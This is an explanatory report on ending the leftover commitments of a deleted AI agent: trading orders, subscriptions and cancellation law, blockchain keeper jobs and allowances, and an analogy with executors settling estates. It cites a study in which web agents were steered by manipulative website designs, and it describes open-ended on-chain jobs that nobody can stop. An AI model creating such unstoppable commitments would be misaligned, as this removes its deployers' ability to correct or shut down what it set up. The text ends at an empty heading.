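Cancel-on-disconnect wouldn't have helped the cookware firm, because the firm trades through a broker whose connection to the exchange stays up when the firm's server goes down. CME's version also leaves good-til-cancelled orders in place, and cancels only orders that were due to end that day or session.

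Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange that keeps customers' orders on its own systems, lets a program start a countdown timer that cancels all of the customer's open orders when it reaches zero. The timer works like a lease, since the program has to keep resetting it to keep the orders open. Kraken recommends a 60-second timer and a reset every 15 to 30 seconds, so that a brief network fault doesn't cancel the orders. If a program resets the timer every 20 seconds and then crashes, the orders stay open for another 40 to 60 seconds.

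A timer can cancel the orders of a program that has frozen with its connection still open, which cancel-on-disconnect might miss. But if a separate process resets the timer and the firm stops only the agent, the orders stay open. Setting the timer to zero seconds turns it off. Kraken advises customers to do this before planned maintenance, because otherwise the timer cancels their orders when trading resumes. If somebody killed the agent during the maintenance, its orders would then have no timer running. The timer also stays off after it fires until a program starts it again.

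### Late cancellations and broken hedges

A request to cancel an order takes time to reach the exchange, and the order can fill in the meantime. Suppose the bookkeeper had spotted the copper order on the morning of 20 August:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | The bookkeeper clicks "Cancel" |
| 10:00:00.040 | Another trader's offer to sell three contracts at $4.60 reaches the exchange and fills three-quarters of the order |
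| 10:00:00.090 | The cancellation reaches the exchange, which removes the fourth contract |

The broker's screen would correctly show the order as cancelled, but the firm would own three contracts. If the other trader had offered all four, the exchange would have rejected the cancellation as too late. The firm therefore has to wait for the order's final status and then check what it owns. The race between filling and cancelling an order matters most when the price is close to the limit, which is also when somebody is most likely to notice the order and try to cancel it.

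Cancelling everything at once can do harm too. Suppose the agent agrees to buy 10,000 pounds of copper sheet at $4.70 a pound for next season. To protect the firm against a fall in the price, it also places an order to sell four futures contracts at $4.70. If copper then falls, the profit on the futures roughly offsets the sheet's loss in value. Traders call this a hedge and the two transactions its legs.

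The firm shuts down the agent and cancels all its open orders before the futures order fills. The supplier has already accepted the order for the sheet, so that purchase stands. When copper falls to $4.30, the sheet loses $4,000 in value and the firm has no futures profit to offset the loss. If the firm had left the futures order open and it had filled at $4.70, the profit on the futures would have roughly offset the loss on the sheet.

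Cancelling a stop-loss order, which sells a holding if its price falls to a set level, can also leave the holding unprotected. Before cancelling the agent's orders, someone who understands them should list the firm's holdings and commitments next to the open orders and decide which belong together. If nobody can do that quickly, the firm can cancel the orders that would add to its risk and leave the protective ones until someone has reviewed them. A timer would cancel both kinds, so it suits an agent whose orders don't protect anything else.

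### What regulators require of trading firms

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 (the Market Access Rule) applies to brokers with direct access to stock exchanges and similar markets. They must have controls that block orders above preset credit limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself, not leave them to its customer. The rule doesn't cover futures, and a small forgotten order would pass its checks because it looks the same as an order the customer still wants.

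The SEC first enforced its market access rule in 2013, when it fined Knight Capital, a large US broker, $12 million over an incident caused by old code left on a server. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new trading software in stages on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software used the same setting that had once switched that function on. On 1 August, the old function turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. While trying to stop it, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too.

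In the European Union, Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders at every trading venue they are connected to. The regulation's term for this is "kill functionality". Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

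The cookware firm isn't an investment firm, so Article 12 doesn't apply to it, but it needs the same information. If the agent and the purchasing manager trade through one login, the broker's list won't show who placed which order. A sub-account for the agent would let the firm see which holdings the agent had bought and cancel the agent's orders without affecting the manager's.

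## When a service makes cancelling difficult: law and practice

Once the cookware firm finds the account, it knows what to cancel, but the price-data company decides how customers cancel. The company has a reason to make the process slow, because it earns $90 for every month the firm fails to cancel.

Most subscriptions rely on what US regulators call a negative option, a contract term that lets the seller treat a customer's silence as agreement to pay. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining negative option billing* that sellers renew by default because subscribers who had to reconfirm every month would sometimes forget or reconsider. A deleted agent can't send a cancellation, so its subscriptions renew too.

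*Selling Subscriptions*, by the economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney, uses payment-card records for ten popular services to estimate how much they earn from subscribers who forget to cancel. When a bank replaces a card, some subscribers have to enter the new details to keep a service, and far more of them than usual let it lapse. From that increase, the economists estimated that inattention raised the services' revenue by between 14 per cent and more than 200 per cent, compared with fully attentive customers. They did not measure the effect of making cancellation difficult, but a service that earns this much from forgetful customers has little reason to make cancelling easy.

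### Common barriers

| Barrier | What the customer meets | Extra difficulty after an agent's shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-only cancellation | A queue, often only in office hours | The caller has to answer questions about an account the agent opened |
| Retention offer | A discount or a pause before the final button | A paused subscription looks cancelled, then starts charging again |
| Identity check | A code sent to the phone or mailbox on file | The firm may have deleted the agent's mailbox |
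| Hidden control | A link several menus deep, or under an unexpected name | Nobody at the firm has used the site before |

Old receipts can show how to cancel when a service hides the option. According to Rijo, Mastercard requires subscription merchants to send a receipt with cancellation instructions after every charge. At the cookware firm, those receipts would be in the agent's mailbox.

In early 2024, consumer protection authorities from 26 countries examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. About three-quarters used at least one design that might manipulate customers. Among sellers with automatic renewal, 81 per cent gave customers no way to turn it off while signing up, and 70 per cent didn't explain how to cancel. These figures cover what buyers see when they sign up, not how many later tried to cancel and failed.

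There may be no good figures for how long cancelling takes or how often people try without succeeding. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked the public about both in March 2026. It does count complaints about negative options, which are offers that treat a customer's silence as consent to be charged. These complaints rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025, according to the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). Some of that rise may reflect the growing number of subscriptions.

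### The FTC's click-to-cancel rule

The FTC adopted its first negative option rule in 1973 for plans such as book clubs, in which the seller announces each item and ships it unless the customer declines. The rule never covered automatic renewals or free trials. In 2024, FTC staff estimated that it applied to only 25 sellers.

In October 2024, the FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to extend it to every kind of negative option, whether sold online, by phone or in person. The new version had four main requirements:

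- Sellers must not misrepresent any material fact.
- They must disclose the important terms right beside the place where the customer agrees.
- They must get consent to the renewal separately from the rest of the sale.
- They must offer a simple way to cancel that stops the charges immediately and is at least as easy to use as the sign-up.

The last requirement gave the rule its popular name, "click to cancel". The rule never took full effect because the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down all of it on 8 July 2025 in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, six days before companies had to comply with its main provisions.

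The court's reason was procedural. If an amendment to a rule will affect the national economy by $100 million or more a year, the FTC must first publish a preliminary analysis of its costs, benefits and alternatives. The FTC estimated that this amendment would fall below the threshold, so it skipped the analysis. The official who ran a hearing on the costs in early 2024 disagreed with the estimate. The FTC had counted 106,000 businesses with negative options, so an average cost of about $943 each would reach $100 million. The FTC still published only a final analysis, alongside the finished rule.

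The FTC argued that the omission had done no harm, since even its lowest estimate of the benefits was seven times its highest estimate of costs. But the Eighth Circuit held that businesses had lost a chance to argue for less burdensome alternatives while the FTC could still change its mind. The judges didn't decide whether the FTC had the power to adopt such a broad rule, so a new version could face that challenge.

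In March 2026, the FTC restarted its rulemaking with an advance notice, which asks for comments before there is any draft text. Comments closed on 13 April. Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that the FTC could then propose a rule, propose specific amendments or do nothing further. The FTC does not appear to have made a proposal by early December 2026.

### Objections from businesses

Trade groups told the court that a single rule couldn't suit every recurring sale, from gym memberships to alarm monitoring. The cable industry's association estimated that compliance would cost each major operator $12 million to $25 million. Melissa Holyoak, one of the two dissenting commissioners, warned that honest companies might drop renewals their customers liked. Steptoe (2026), another law firm, objected that the rule would have let the FTC seek penalties for false statements unrelated to the renewal.

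The FTC replied that it had plenty of evidence of abuse across industries, including dozens of its own cases. Its argument about cost was less convincing. It had first said that compliance would be cheap because most sellers already had adequate disclosures and ways to cancel, but the hearing official pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with the widespread abuse the FTC described.

Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026) quotes the FTC's head of consumer protection, Christopher Mufarrige, as saying that automatic renewal lowers transaction costs and keeps services running without interruption. Those benefits are a good argument against making customers reconfirm every month, but a weak one against an easy cancel button, because a customer who wants the service doesn't have to press it. The objections to the rule's breadth are more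 persuasive than any objection to easy cancellation.

### ROSCA and the Amazon settlement

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010 still applies to negative options sold online. A seller must clearly disclose all material terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. The Act doesn't specify how simple these must be, which is partly why the FTC wanted a more detailed rule.

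The disclosure requirement matters for agents because an agent looking for the lowest price may choose a cheap trial. Rijo reports that in January 2026 the FTC accused the question-and-answer site JustAnswer of advertising access for between $1 and $5 and then charging up to $125 a month. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* describes a suit that the FTC, Utah and Nevada filed on 2 October, partly under ROSCA, against a contact lens retailer that allegedly failed to explain properly how customers could cancel automatic refills.

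The largest ROSCA case concerned Amazon Prime. The FTC sued in June 2023, alleging that Amazon used confusing pages to enrol people without their knowledge, then deliberately made it hard to cancel. According to the complaint, Amazon staff named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. It took customers through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Business Insider reported in 2022, from internal documents, that Prime cancellations had dropped by 14 per cent at one point after Amazon introduced the process. The figure comes from one company and not from a controlled experiment, but it gives some idea of how much a few extra pages can reduce cancellations.

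Amazon settled on 25 September 2025, the fourth day of the trial, for $2.5 billion. The FTC received a $1 billion penalty, and the other $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million people, or about $43 each on average. Amazon must:

- show a clear button for declining Prime, instead of one reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping"
- disclose the price, the dates of charges, whether the subscription renews and how to cancel
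- let customers cancel by the same method they used to sign up, without difficulty, cost or delay
- pay for an independent supervisor to check that the refunds go out properly

Two Amazon executives must also comply with the settlement for three years, according to Goodwin (2025), a law firm. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) notes that neither Amazon nor the executives admitted guilt, and Amazon told Smith (2025) that it had "always followed the law". However, eight days before the settlement, the trial judge had ruled for the FTC on some of the ROSCA violations.

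### Cancellation rules in US states, the UK and the EU

State laws stayed in force when the federal rule fell, and several places have since tightened theirs.

| Place | Date of effect | Main rule on cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| California | Amendments from 1 July 2025 | Customers can cancel by the same means they used to sign up |
| New York State | Amendments from 5 November 2025 | Cancelling must be as easy as signing up |
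| New York City | 1 October 2026 | Cancelling must be as easy as signing up |
| United Kingdom | Autumn 2026 at the earliest, after a delay from spring 2026 | Customers who sign up online can cancel online, and get reminders and extra cooling-off periods |
| European Union | 19 June 2026 | Websites need a withdrawal function, for use during the cooling-off period (usually 14 days) |
| Germany | 1 July 2022 | Websites that sell subscriptions need a cancellation button |

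New York City's consumer department announced the final text of its rule in July, according to TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026). The UK regime is part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The government has already delayed it once, so a customer should check that it has begun before relying on it.

California law lets a company show a retention offer to a customer who is cancelling online, but the company must also display a prominent "click to cancel" option. If the customer leaves a voicemail asking to cancel, the company has one business day to process the request or call back.

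Germany's cancellation button is more useful against a forgotten subscription than the EU's withdrawal function, which covers only the first days of a contract, because the button works at any stage. If a company fails to provide one, the customer can end the contract at any time without notice. German courts have ruled that companies can't put the button behind a login page, which would help someone who had lost the password.

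### When the customer is a company

Most of these protections are for consumers. California and New York State define a consumer as an individual who buys for personal, family or household purposes, and the UK, EU and German rules also exclude business purchases. These rules therefore do not cover the cookware firm's price-data subscription, even if the purchasing manager opened the account in their own name on the firm's behalf.

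ROSCA may reach further. In 2022, the FTC used it against First American Payment Systems, a card processor that sold its services to small businesses, over hidden terms and difficult cancellation. But only the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce ROSCA, so the cookware firm could complain to them but couldn't sue the data company under the Act.

The 2024 rule would have covered business customers too, but a new one might not. In its March 2026 notice, the FTC asked whether unfair practices are less common in deals between "sophisticated business entities", and it may exempt such deals if it decides that the practices are less common there.

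New York also has an older law that protects businesses. In some service contracts, an automatic renewal clause is unenforceable unless the supplier sends a reminder between 15 and 30 days before the customer's deadline for refusing the renewal. The law covers services to property, such as maintenance and repair, so it's doubtful that a data subscription would count.

The firm will therefore depend mainly on its contract. Suppose the price-data contract renews every 1 March and requires 60 days' written notice. The firm has to give notice by 31 December or owe another 12 payments of $90, a total of $1,080. Blocking the card wouldn't remove the debt. Even if the website also has a cancel button, the firm should send the notice exactly as the contract describes and keep proof of delivery.

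### Cancellation by a representative or by software

A service may also refuse a valid cancellation because the wrong person sent it. This is partly a sensible precaution, since a stranger or an angry former employee could otherwise close a company's accounts.

Under section 174 of the German Civil Code, if a representative cancels a contract without enclosing a written authorisation, the other side can reject the cancellation for that reason, provided it does so promptly. It can't do so if the customer has already told it about the representative's authority. The cookware firm could take the same precaution in any country by writing to the data company, from an address already on the account, to name the person who will cancel. If the deleted agent's address is the only one on the account, the firm will first have to prove that it owns the account.

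Some businesses, such as the budgeting app Rocket Money, cancel subscriptions for their users. There is little public evidence on how often services accept or refuse these requests. In the March 2026 notice, the FTC was still asking whether subscription managers and other third parties take part in cancellations, and what effect they have.

Services may be even more reluctant to deal with an AI agent. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon argued that such agents should identify themselves and respect a service's decision about whether to allow them. A service that bans automated access in its terms could make the same argument about an agent that logs in to cancel a subscription.

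These barriers can also work on agents. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), Cuvin, Zhu and Yang tested web agents on 700 tasks containing manipulative designs. The agents were steered to the designer's preferred outcome in more than 70 per cent of tasks, compared with an average of 31 per cent for people. The models tested are now more than a year old. Newer ones may do better, but it would be unwise to assume so without testing them.

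Suppose the firm tells a new agent to "deal with" the price-data subscription, and the website offers half price for three months in return for another year. The agent may accept because the offer looks like a saving. The firm then owes three payments of $45 and nine of $90, or $945, for data that nobody reads. A better instruction would be to cancel, refuse every offer (including a pause), and hand over to a person if the site asks for a phone call or an identity check. Somebody should then save the confirmation and check the next two card statements for charges.

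Cancelling is usually easier at the start. Many services let a customer turn off renewal on the first day and keep access until the paid period ends. If the cookware agent had turned off renewal when it opened the account, while its login and mailbox still worked, the firm would have needed to act only if it wanted to keep the data.

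## Scheduled transactions on blockchains

The cookware firm's blockchain job pays an overseas supplier on the first of every month. No vendor will try to talk the firm out of cancelling, but the firm needs the right private key to do so, and the program that makes the payments may not include a way to stop them.

### Why a smart contract can't start itself

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, has two kinds of account. The holder of an ordinary account's private key can sign transactions, which are instructions to the network. A contract account has no private key, and its code runs only when a transaction reaches it, so a contract cannot start itself at a scheduled time. The company Gelato built a service to address this problem.

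A contract written to pay the supplier on the first of the month does nothing on that day until somebody sends it a transaction. If the firm's server sent it, switching off the server would stop the payments. The agent instead used a keeper network, a group of independent operators who watch for a condition and send the transaction for a fee.

### From registration to payment

Chainlink, which also supplies price data to blockchains, ran one of the main keeper networks, Chainlink Automation. A job there worked like this:

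1. The agent registers the job with the registry, a smart contract that lists jobs and holds their fee money. According to the registry's code, *AutomationRegistryLogicA2_3*, the entry names the contract to call, the type of condition, a limit on gas (the unit of computing work that fees are based on) and an admin address that can cancel the job. The agent deposits LINK, Chainlink's token, to pay the fees.
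2. At every new block of transactions, the operators' computers run the contract's `checkUpkeep` function on their own copies of the chain. Here it tests whether a payment is due. These checks are free.
3. The operators agree on which jobs are due and sign a joint report, as Chainlink's *Automation Architecture* describes. They take turns to send transactions, so they don't race each other for the fee.
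4. One operator sends the transaction. The registry checks the signatures and calls the contract's `performUpkeep` function, which releases the money. If the network doesn't confirm the transaction within a few blocks, the operator resends it at a higher gas price.
5. The registry deducts the fee from the job's deposit.

The network keeps running the job even if some operators are offline.

### How long a deposit lasts

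Chainlink's *Automation Billing and Costs* gives an example of a run that cost 0.008077 LINK on Polygon, a blockchain with low fees. The operators stop running a job when its balance falls to a minimum, which Chainlink sets high enough to cover a spike in gas prices. If the balance is B, the minimum is M and each run costs c, the job has (B − M) / c runs left, rounded up.

Suppose the agent deposited 5 LINK and the minimum is 0.1 LINK. The job then has 4.9 / 0.008077, or 607, runs left if prices stay the same.

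| How often the job runs | How long 5 LINK lasts |
|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes | 2 days 3 hours |
| Every hour | 25 days |
| Every month | 50 years 7 months |

The monthly job could last even longer. Chainlink's example applies the operators' 70 per cent premium to the whole gas cost, but the formula printed above it does not apply the premium to the fixed overhead. By that formula, a run costs about 0.0067 LINK and the deposit would last 61 years.

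The money for paying the supplier will run out much sooner. If the agent put $24,000 into the payment contract and each payment is $2,000, the contract can make 12 payments. A deployer therefore has to check both balances, because the one that covers fewer runs determines how many payments can still be made.

An empty balance also doesn't delete the job. Anyone can add LINK to the balance, including a colleague who gets Chainlink's optional low-balance email and assumes the job matters. The minimum balance depends on the current gas price, so a job that stops when gas is expensive may start again when the price falls, without a top-up.

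Some services don't depend on a deposit. Gelato's *transaction pays for itself* describes an option in which the contract pays the transaction fee for each run from its own funds. KeeperHub, a newer service, lets workflows on its paid plans run past their limit and charges for the extra runs, at $2 per 1,000 on one plan.

### Closures in 2026

Most of the services that might have held the cookware job have closed or were due to close this year. Gelato shut down its automation product, Web3 Functions, on 31 March 2026, according to *Migrate from Gelato Functions*, a guide by its competitor KeeperHub. Chainlink scheduled version 1 of Automation to end on 30 June and version 2.1 on 31 July. Its notice doesn't mention version 2.3, so anyone with a job there would need to check the registry for recent runs. OpenZeppelin, a blockchain security company, planned to retire its hosted Defender service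 on 1 July and offered software that customers could run on their own servers (Hoogenkamp, 2025).

Chainlink's replacement is the Chainlink Runtime Environment (CRE). Users still had to apply for early access before deploying a workflow. A CRE workflow can start at set times, after an event on a blockchain, or when another program sends a web request. Coinbase's *x402 + Chainlink* describes a payment system that lets AI agents start these workflows and pay for them.

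When a keeper service closes, the contract and the money in it remain. Chainlink offers a migration template in which a CRE workflow calls the old contract through a new "receiver" contract. A developer who moves all the firm's jobs across in one afternoon could therefore restart the supplier payments without checking what they were for. Before its July deadline, Chainlink scheduled interruptions of 4, 8 and 24 hours. A deployer could similarly pause unexplained jobs for a day to see who complains, though a monthly job needs a pause that covers its due date.

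Some contracts accept calls only from Gelato's addresses. If Gelato's service closes and nobody can change that list, no other service can run the job, and any money that only the job could release stays locked in the contract.

### Ways to end a job

| What happens | Who can do it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation at the registry | The job's admin or the registry's owner | The contract and its money |
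| The fee balance runs out | Nobody has to act | The job, which anyone can top up |
| A pause in the contract | Whoever the contract's code names, if it has a pause function | The job, which resumes when the pause ends |
| Withdrawal of a token allowance | The owner of the tokens | The job, but it can't take those tokens |
| The condition can no longer be met | Depends on the condition | The job, which may stay listed indefinitely |

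A Chainlink Automation job can keep running briefly after its admin cancels it, because the registry allows a delay for transactions already on their way to go through. The code for version 2.1, *KeeperRegistryBase2 1*, sets this delay at 50 blocks, or about ten minutes on Ethereum. If the firm cancels at five to midnight on the last day of the month, the supplier may still get one more payment. After the delay, the admin can withdraw the unspent LINK.

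A job may still run even if its condition looks impossible to meet. Chainlink's *Smart Contract Automation Explained* mentions a digital artwork that will change its appearance if the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, ever reaches $20,000. Such a job can wait for years at no cost, so an empty run history doesn't show that it has ended. A contract that blocks payments after a fixed date, or after the twelfth payment, gives much better evidence that a job has ended.

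According to Chainlink's *Activating & Pausing Workflows*, CRE doesn't save up the runs a workflow misses while paused, so reactivating one in April won't send the transactions from February and March. The contract might still pay for those months if its code calculates everything owed since the last payment.

### When only the agent had the key

If the agent created the admin key and the firm has wiped the agent's server, nobody at the firm can cancel the job. Chainlink's *Cancel an Upkeep and Withdraw Funds* states that only the admin can cancel. But the registry's code also lets the registry's owner cancel, without the usual delay, so it would be worth asking Chainlink. The firm can still confirm that the job exists, because Chainlink publishes job IDs and makes them searchable by admin address.

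CRE handles a lost key better because a member of an organisation can unlink an address without its private key, according to Chainlink's *Linking Wallet Keys*. Unlinking deletes every workflow registered under the address, including any the firm wants to keep, and is possible only if the agent linked the address to the firm's organisation. CRE also has a private registry, where users control workflows with a login and don't need a wallet key.

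The agent didn't need to be the admin, because Chainlink's registration function takes the admin address as a separate field. The agent could have entered an address that belonged to the firm. A multi-signature wallet, which requires several people's keys to approve a transaction, would suit that role because one person's departure needn't lock the firm out.

### Functions that anyone can call

Cancelling the keeper job doesn't necessarily protect the payment contract. Chainlink gives each job its own forwarder, a contract that passes on the operators' calls. Chainlink's *Secure Upkeeps Using the Forwarder* warns that anyone can call `performUpkeep` on a contract that doesn't check that the call came from its forwarder. Time-based jobs created before 11 December 2025 had this weakness, and Chainlink advised their owners to replace them.

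Some contracts pay a bounty to whoever calls them first once a condition is true. This gives strangers a reason to pay gas for a transaction that usually wouldn't benefit them, such as a cookware firm's payment to its supplier. Operators compete for the bounty by offering higher gas prices. Nobody has to register such a job, so there's no registration to cancel. Bounties are less dependable than a keeper network, because operators may ignore a job when gas costs more than the bounty. But a deployer who wants the job to stop can't count on that, since operators may call the contract once gas prices fall.

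### Hard to stop and impossible to stop

A job is hard to stop if the deployer has to find or persuade someone else who has the power to end it. That might be the registry's owner, the other keyholders of a multi-signature wallet, the developer who can replace the contract's code, or the company that issues the token. The issuers of USDC and USDT, the two largest dollar stablecoins, can freeze the balance at an address, though they are more likely to do it for a court than for a firm that has lost a key.

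Nobody can stop a job if all of these are true:

- the contract's code can't change, and it has no pause or withdrawal function
- the money is already inside it, in a currency that nobody can freeze, such as ether
- anyone may call it, and the reward covers the gas
- its condition will keep coming true

Such a job ends when the money runs out. The cookware firm could ask the supplier to send the payments back, and it can make sure nobody adds more money. If the contract lacks only the reward, the payments will probably stop when the keeper stops, but any outsider could still restart them.

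### Token allowances and session keys

The agent could have given the contract an allowance, which is permission to take tokens from the firm's wallet, instead of depositing $24,000 in it. Under ERC-20, the usual standard for tokens on Ethereum, the owner approves a spender and an amount. The approval has no expiry date and lasts until the spender uses it up or the owner changes it, normally by sending a transaction to set it to zero. An unlimited allowance also covers tokens that reach the wallet years later.

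ERC-20 has no function that lists a wallet's allowances. To find them, someone has to search for past approvals on every blockchain the agent used. Several free websites do this kind of search. Permit2, a contract that the exchange developer Uniswap released in 2022, adds expiry dates to allowances, but the owner first has to give Permit2 an ordinary allowance, which doesn't expire.

In *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022) found that 60 per cent of the 25.4 million approvals they examined on Ethereum up to July 2021 granted unlimited allowances. All 22 applications they studied asked for unlimited approval. Only 0.2 per cent of users consistently approved just the amount they needed and spent it promptly.

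Many people also leave allowances in place after a warning. In January 2022, Multichain, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, disclosed a flaw that let thieves take tokens from wallets with allowances to its contracts, and asked owners to revoke those allowances. About a month later, the owners of 3,101 of the 7,962 affected addresses (39 per cent) still hadn't done so. Some may have had nothing left to steal, so the figure may overstate the number at risk. There seems to be no similar count of forgotten keeper jobs.

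A session key is usually a safer permission for an agent. It is an extra key that a wallet run by a smart contract accepts for limited purposes, such as paying one supplier up to $2,000 a month until 31 December. The wallet checks those limits at every transaction, so an expired key is useless even if a copy remains on an old server. The expiry date is often optional, so the firm should insist on one. The firm should also look for delegations, which have let ordinary Ethereum accounts adopt a contract's code since May 2025. A delegation stays in force until the account's owner replaces or clears it.

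### The argument for execution that nobody can cancel

Keeper companies consider it a weakness if one party can stop a job. Chainlink argues that a single server or a team of developers is a point of failure, and that late execution can cost users money. In a lending contract, for example, somebody has to trigger the sale of a failing borrower's collateral before it loses too much value. If the borrower could block the sale, nobody would lend. Likewise, the cookware firm's overseas supplier can start making pan handles in March because the firm can't back out of paying in April.

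That is a good argument for locking up money the firm already owes. It is much weaker for an open-ended job that an agent set up, because the supplier doesn't need a promise about orders nobody has placed. The agent may also have misread the price or the address, and a contract that can't be changed will repeat the mistake every month. *Corrigibility* requires that anything a system creates stay open to shutdown, which rules out this kind of job if nobody kept a way to end it.

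A notice period is a fairer compromise than a pause button, which would give the firm back its control but also let it refuse a payment it owes. The contract could let the firm cancel at any time, with effect after 60 days, and reserve the money for payments due before then. The supplier would be sure of two months' payments, and a forgotten job could cost the firm at most two or three more payments after somebody noticed it. The agent would have to build this in at the start, and the firm would have to hold the key needed to give notice.

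## How executors find and end a dead person's commitments

When the cookware firm deleted its agent, it lost the only complete record of what the agent had set up. Executors face much the same problem when they settle a dead person's estate, which means collecting what the person owned, paying what they owed and passing on the rest. Few people leave a full list of their accounts, and their landlords, insurers and magazine publishers carry on until somebody tells them to stop. Probate law, which governs this work, lets an executor finish without a complete list.

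### The search for debts and accounts

The executor first gets proof of authority, such as a letter of appointment from a US court or a grant of probate in England. Any bank can rely on this document, even if its staff have never met the executor, because a court issued it.

The executor then has the dead person's post redirected, so that bills arrive even from companies the executor didn't know about. The redirection needs to last at least a year to catch annual renewals. *Finding Estate Debts (UT)*, a guide from the executor software company EstateExec, says that insurance premiums, card balances and utility bills quickly turn up in the post. It also suggests getting a credit report, which may show debts that the post doesn't.

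Bank statements show regular payments, and old tax returns can point to savings accounts, rented property and pensions. Neither is likely to show a free email account.

When a bank is told about a death, it usually freezes any account held in the dead person's sole name, which stops the account's standing orders and direct debits. A company that the executor never found may then write to ask for its money. A deployer can do something similar by closing a card that only the agent used. That would reveal the price-data subscription, but not the forwarding rule, which costs nothing to run.

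### Notices to creditors and the final deadline

Executors write to the creditors they know about and publish a notice for everyone else. In the United States, many states base their rules on the Uniform Probate Code, a model law that each state can change. The code's official comments, reproduced in the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 491, L.D. 671*, describe three time limits for debts that arose before the death:

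- A newspaper notice gives creditors four months from its first publication.
- A letter gives its recipient 60 days, or until the end of the four months if that is later.
- All claims end one year after the death, whether or not anyone has opened the estate.

If the executor first publishes a notice at time P and writes to a creditor at time M, both counted from the death, that creditor's deadline is

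min(1 year, max(P + 4 months, M + 60 days))

Suppose the cookware firm's founder dies on 1 March. The executor publishes a notice on 1 April, discovers in July that a builder has not been paid, and writes to the builder on 20 July.

| Creditor | Notice | Last day to claim |
|---|---|---|
| Someone the executor couldn't reasonably have found | Newspaper, 1 April | 1 August |
| The builder | Newspaper, 1 April; letter, 20 July | 18 September |
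| Someone the executor knew about but didn't write to | Newspaper, 1 April | Probably 1 March the next year |

The third creditor gets longer because of *Tulsa Professional Collection Services v. Pope* (1988), a US Supreme Court case about an unpaid hospital bill. Oklahoma gave creditors two months from a published notice to file claims, and the collection company missed the deadline. The court held that a state can't use newspaper notice alone to cut off a creditor whom the executor knows about or could find with reasonable effort. According to *The Colorado Non-claim Statute*, publication can still be enough for other creditors, and an executor needn't write to people whose claims are "conjectural". The table says "probably" because the ruling may not cover executors who work without court supervision.

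The code's drafters responded in 1989 by cutting the final deadline from three years to one, so that the need to find and write to creditors wouldn't keep estates open too long. They thought heirs were unlikely to stay quiet for a year to avoid paying, because an unpaid creditor can force the estate open and heirs have no proof that they own the property while they wait. They also judged that extra procedures for tracing creditors would cost more than they were worth, since most estates pay their bills.

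US states set different deadlines for creditors' claims. Maine Revised Statutes' *Limitations on presentation of claims* sets the final deadline at nine months, while Utah Code's *Notice to creditors* allows three months after publication. English law protects an executor from unknown creditors if the executor advertises and waits at least two months, but those creditors can still pursue the people who inherited.

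An executor doesn't have to find every debt, because a creditor nobody knew about generally can't collect after the final deadline. Executors have a reason to wait for that deadline, since one who pays some creditors early may have to compensate others personally if the estate runs out of money. The expiry date on a Microsoft Graph subscription works much like this deadline.

A lender can still enforce a mortgage, and an injured person can still claim against the dead person's liability insurance. Debts that arise after the death have their own deadlines. If the executor makes a contract, the other side must bring any claim under it within four months after the executor's performance is due.

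### Access to online accounts

An executor with a court document can usually get information from a bank, but email providers also have to follow privacy law. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), known as RUFADAA, is a model state law that sets out what they may disclose. Ezel's *Digital Estate Plan and Digital Asset Directive*, a template for people planning their estates, says that at least 48 states have adopted it. To decide who gets access, a company looks at these in order:

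1. What the person chose in the company's own online tool, provided the tool lets people change their choice at any time.
2. The person's will, power of attorney or other written directions.
3. The company's terms of service.
4. The default rules in the act.

By default, an executor can get a catalogue of the person's messages, which lists the other party's address and the date and time of each message. To read the messages, the executor needs the person's consent or a court order. The catalogue alone is useful for finding subscriptions, because a message from the same billing address on the third of every month probably means a regular charge.

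The company can choose to give the executor full access to the account, partial access, or a copy of its records. A copy shows the executor what to cancel but doesn't let them sign in. It includes only what the person could have seen on the day the company received the request, so it won't contain a password-reset message that the executor later asks another service to send.

Google's Inactive Account Manager and Apple's Legacy Contact are online tools of the kind that comes first in this order. Google's tool lets a user choose a period of inactivity, from 3 to 18 months, after which Google notifies up to ten chosen people and shares the data the user selected for them. The user can also have Google delete the account. Google judges inactivity partly by sign-ins and Gmail use, so a leftover program that keeps using the account might delay the notice.

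Apple's tool gives the chosen contact access when they present an access key and a death certificate, rather than after a period of inactivity. The contact can then download photos, messages, files and backups for three years before Apple deletes the account. Apple doesn't hand over saved passwords or payment details, so the contact may find a subscription but be unable to sign in and cancel it.

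The UK also has a central notification service, Tell Us Once, which reports a death to the tax, pensions, passport and driving licence authorities and the local council. It doesn't cover private companies, although many banks accept notices through a separate industry service. Nothing similar exists for AI agents. Even Parecki's proposal for revoking all of a user's tokens requires a separate request to each service.

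RUFADAA wouldn't help the cookware firm. It covers people who manage the affairs of an individual, and it excludes an employer's records that staff use in the ordinary course of business. The firm can open its own employees' work mailboxes without the act. The price-data account is in the agent's name, and the firm has no death certificate to show for an agent.

### How often accounts go unfound

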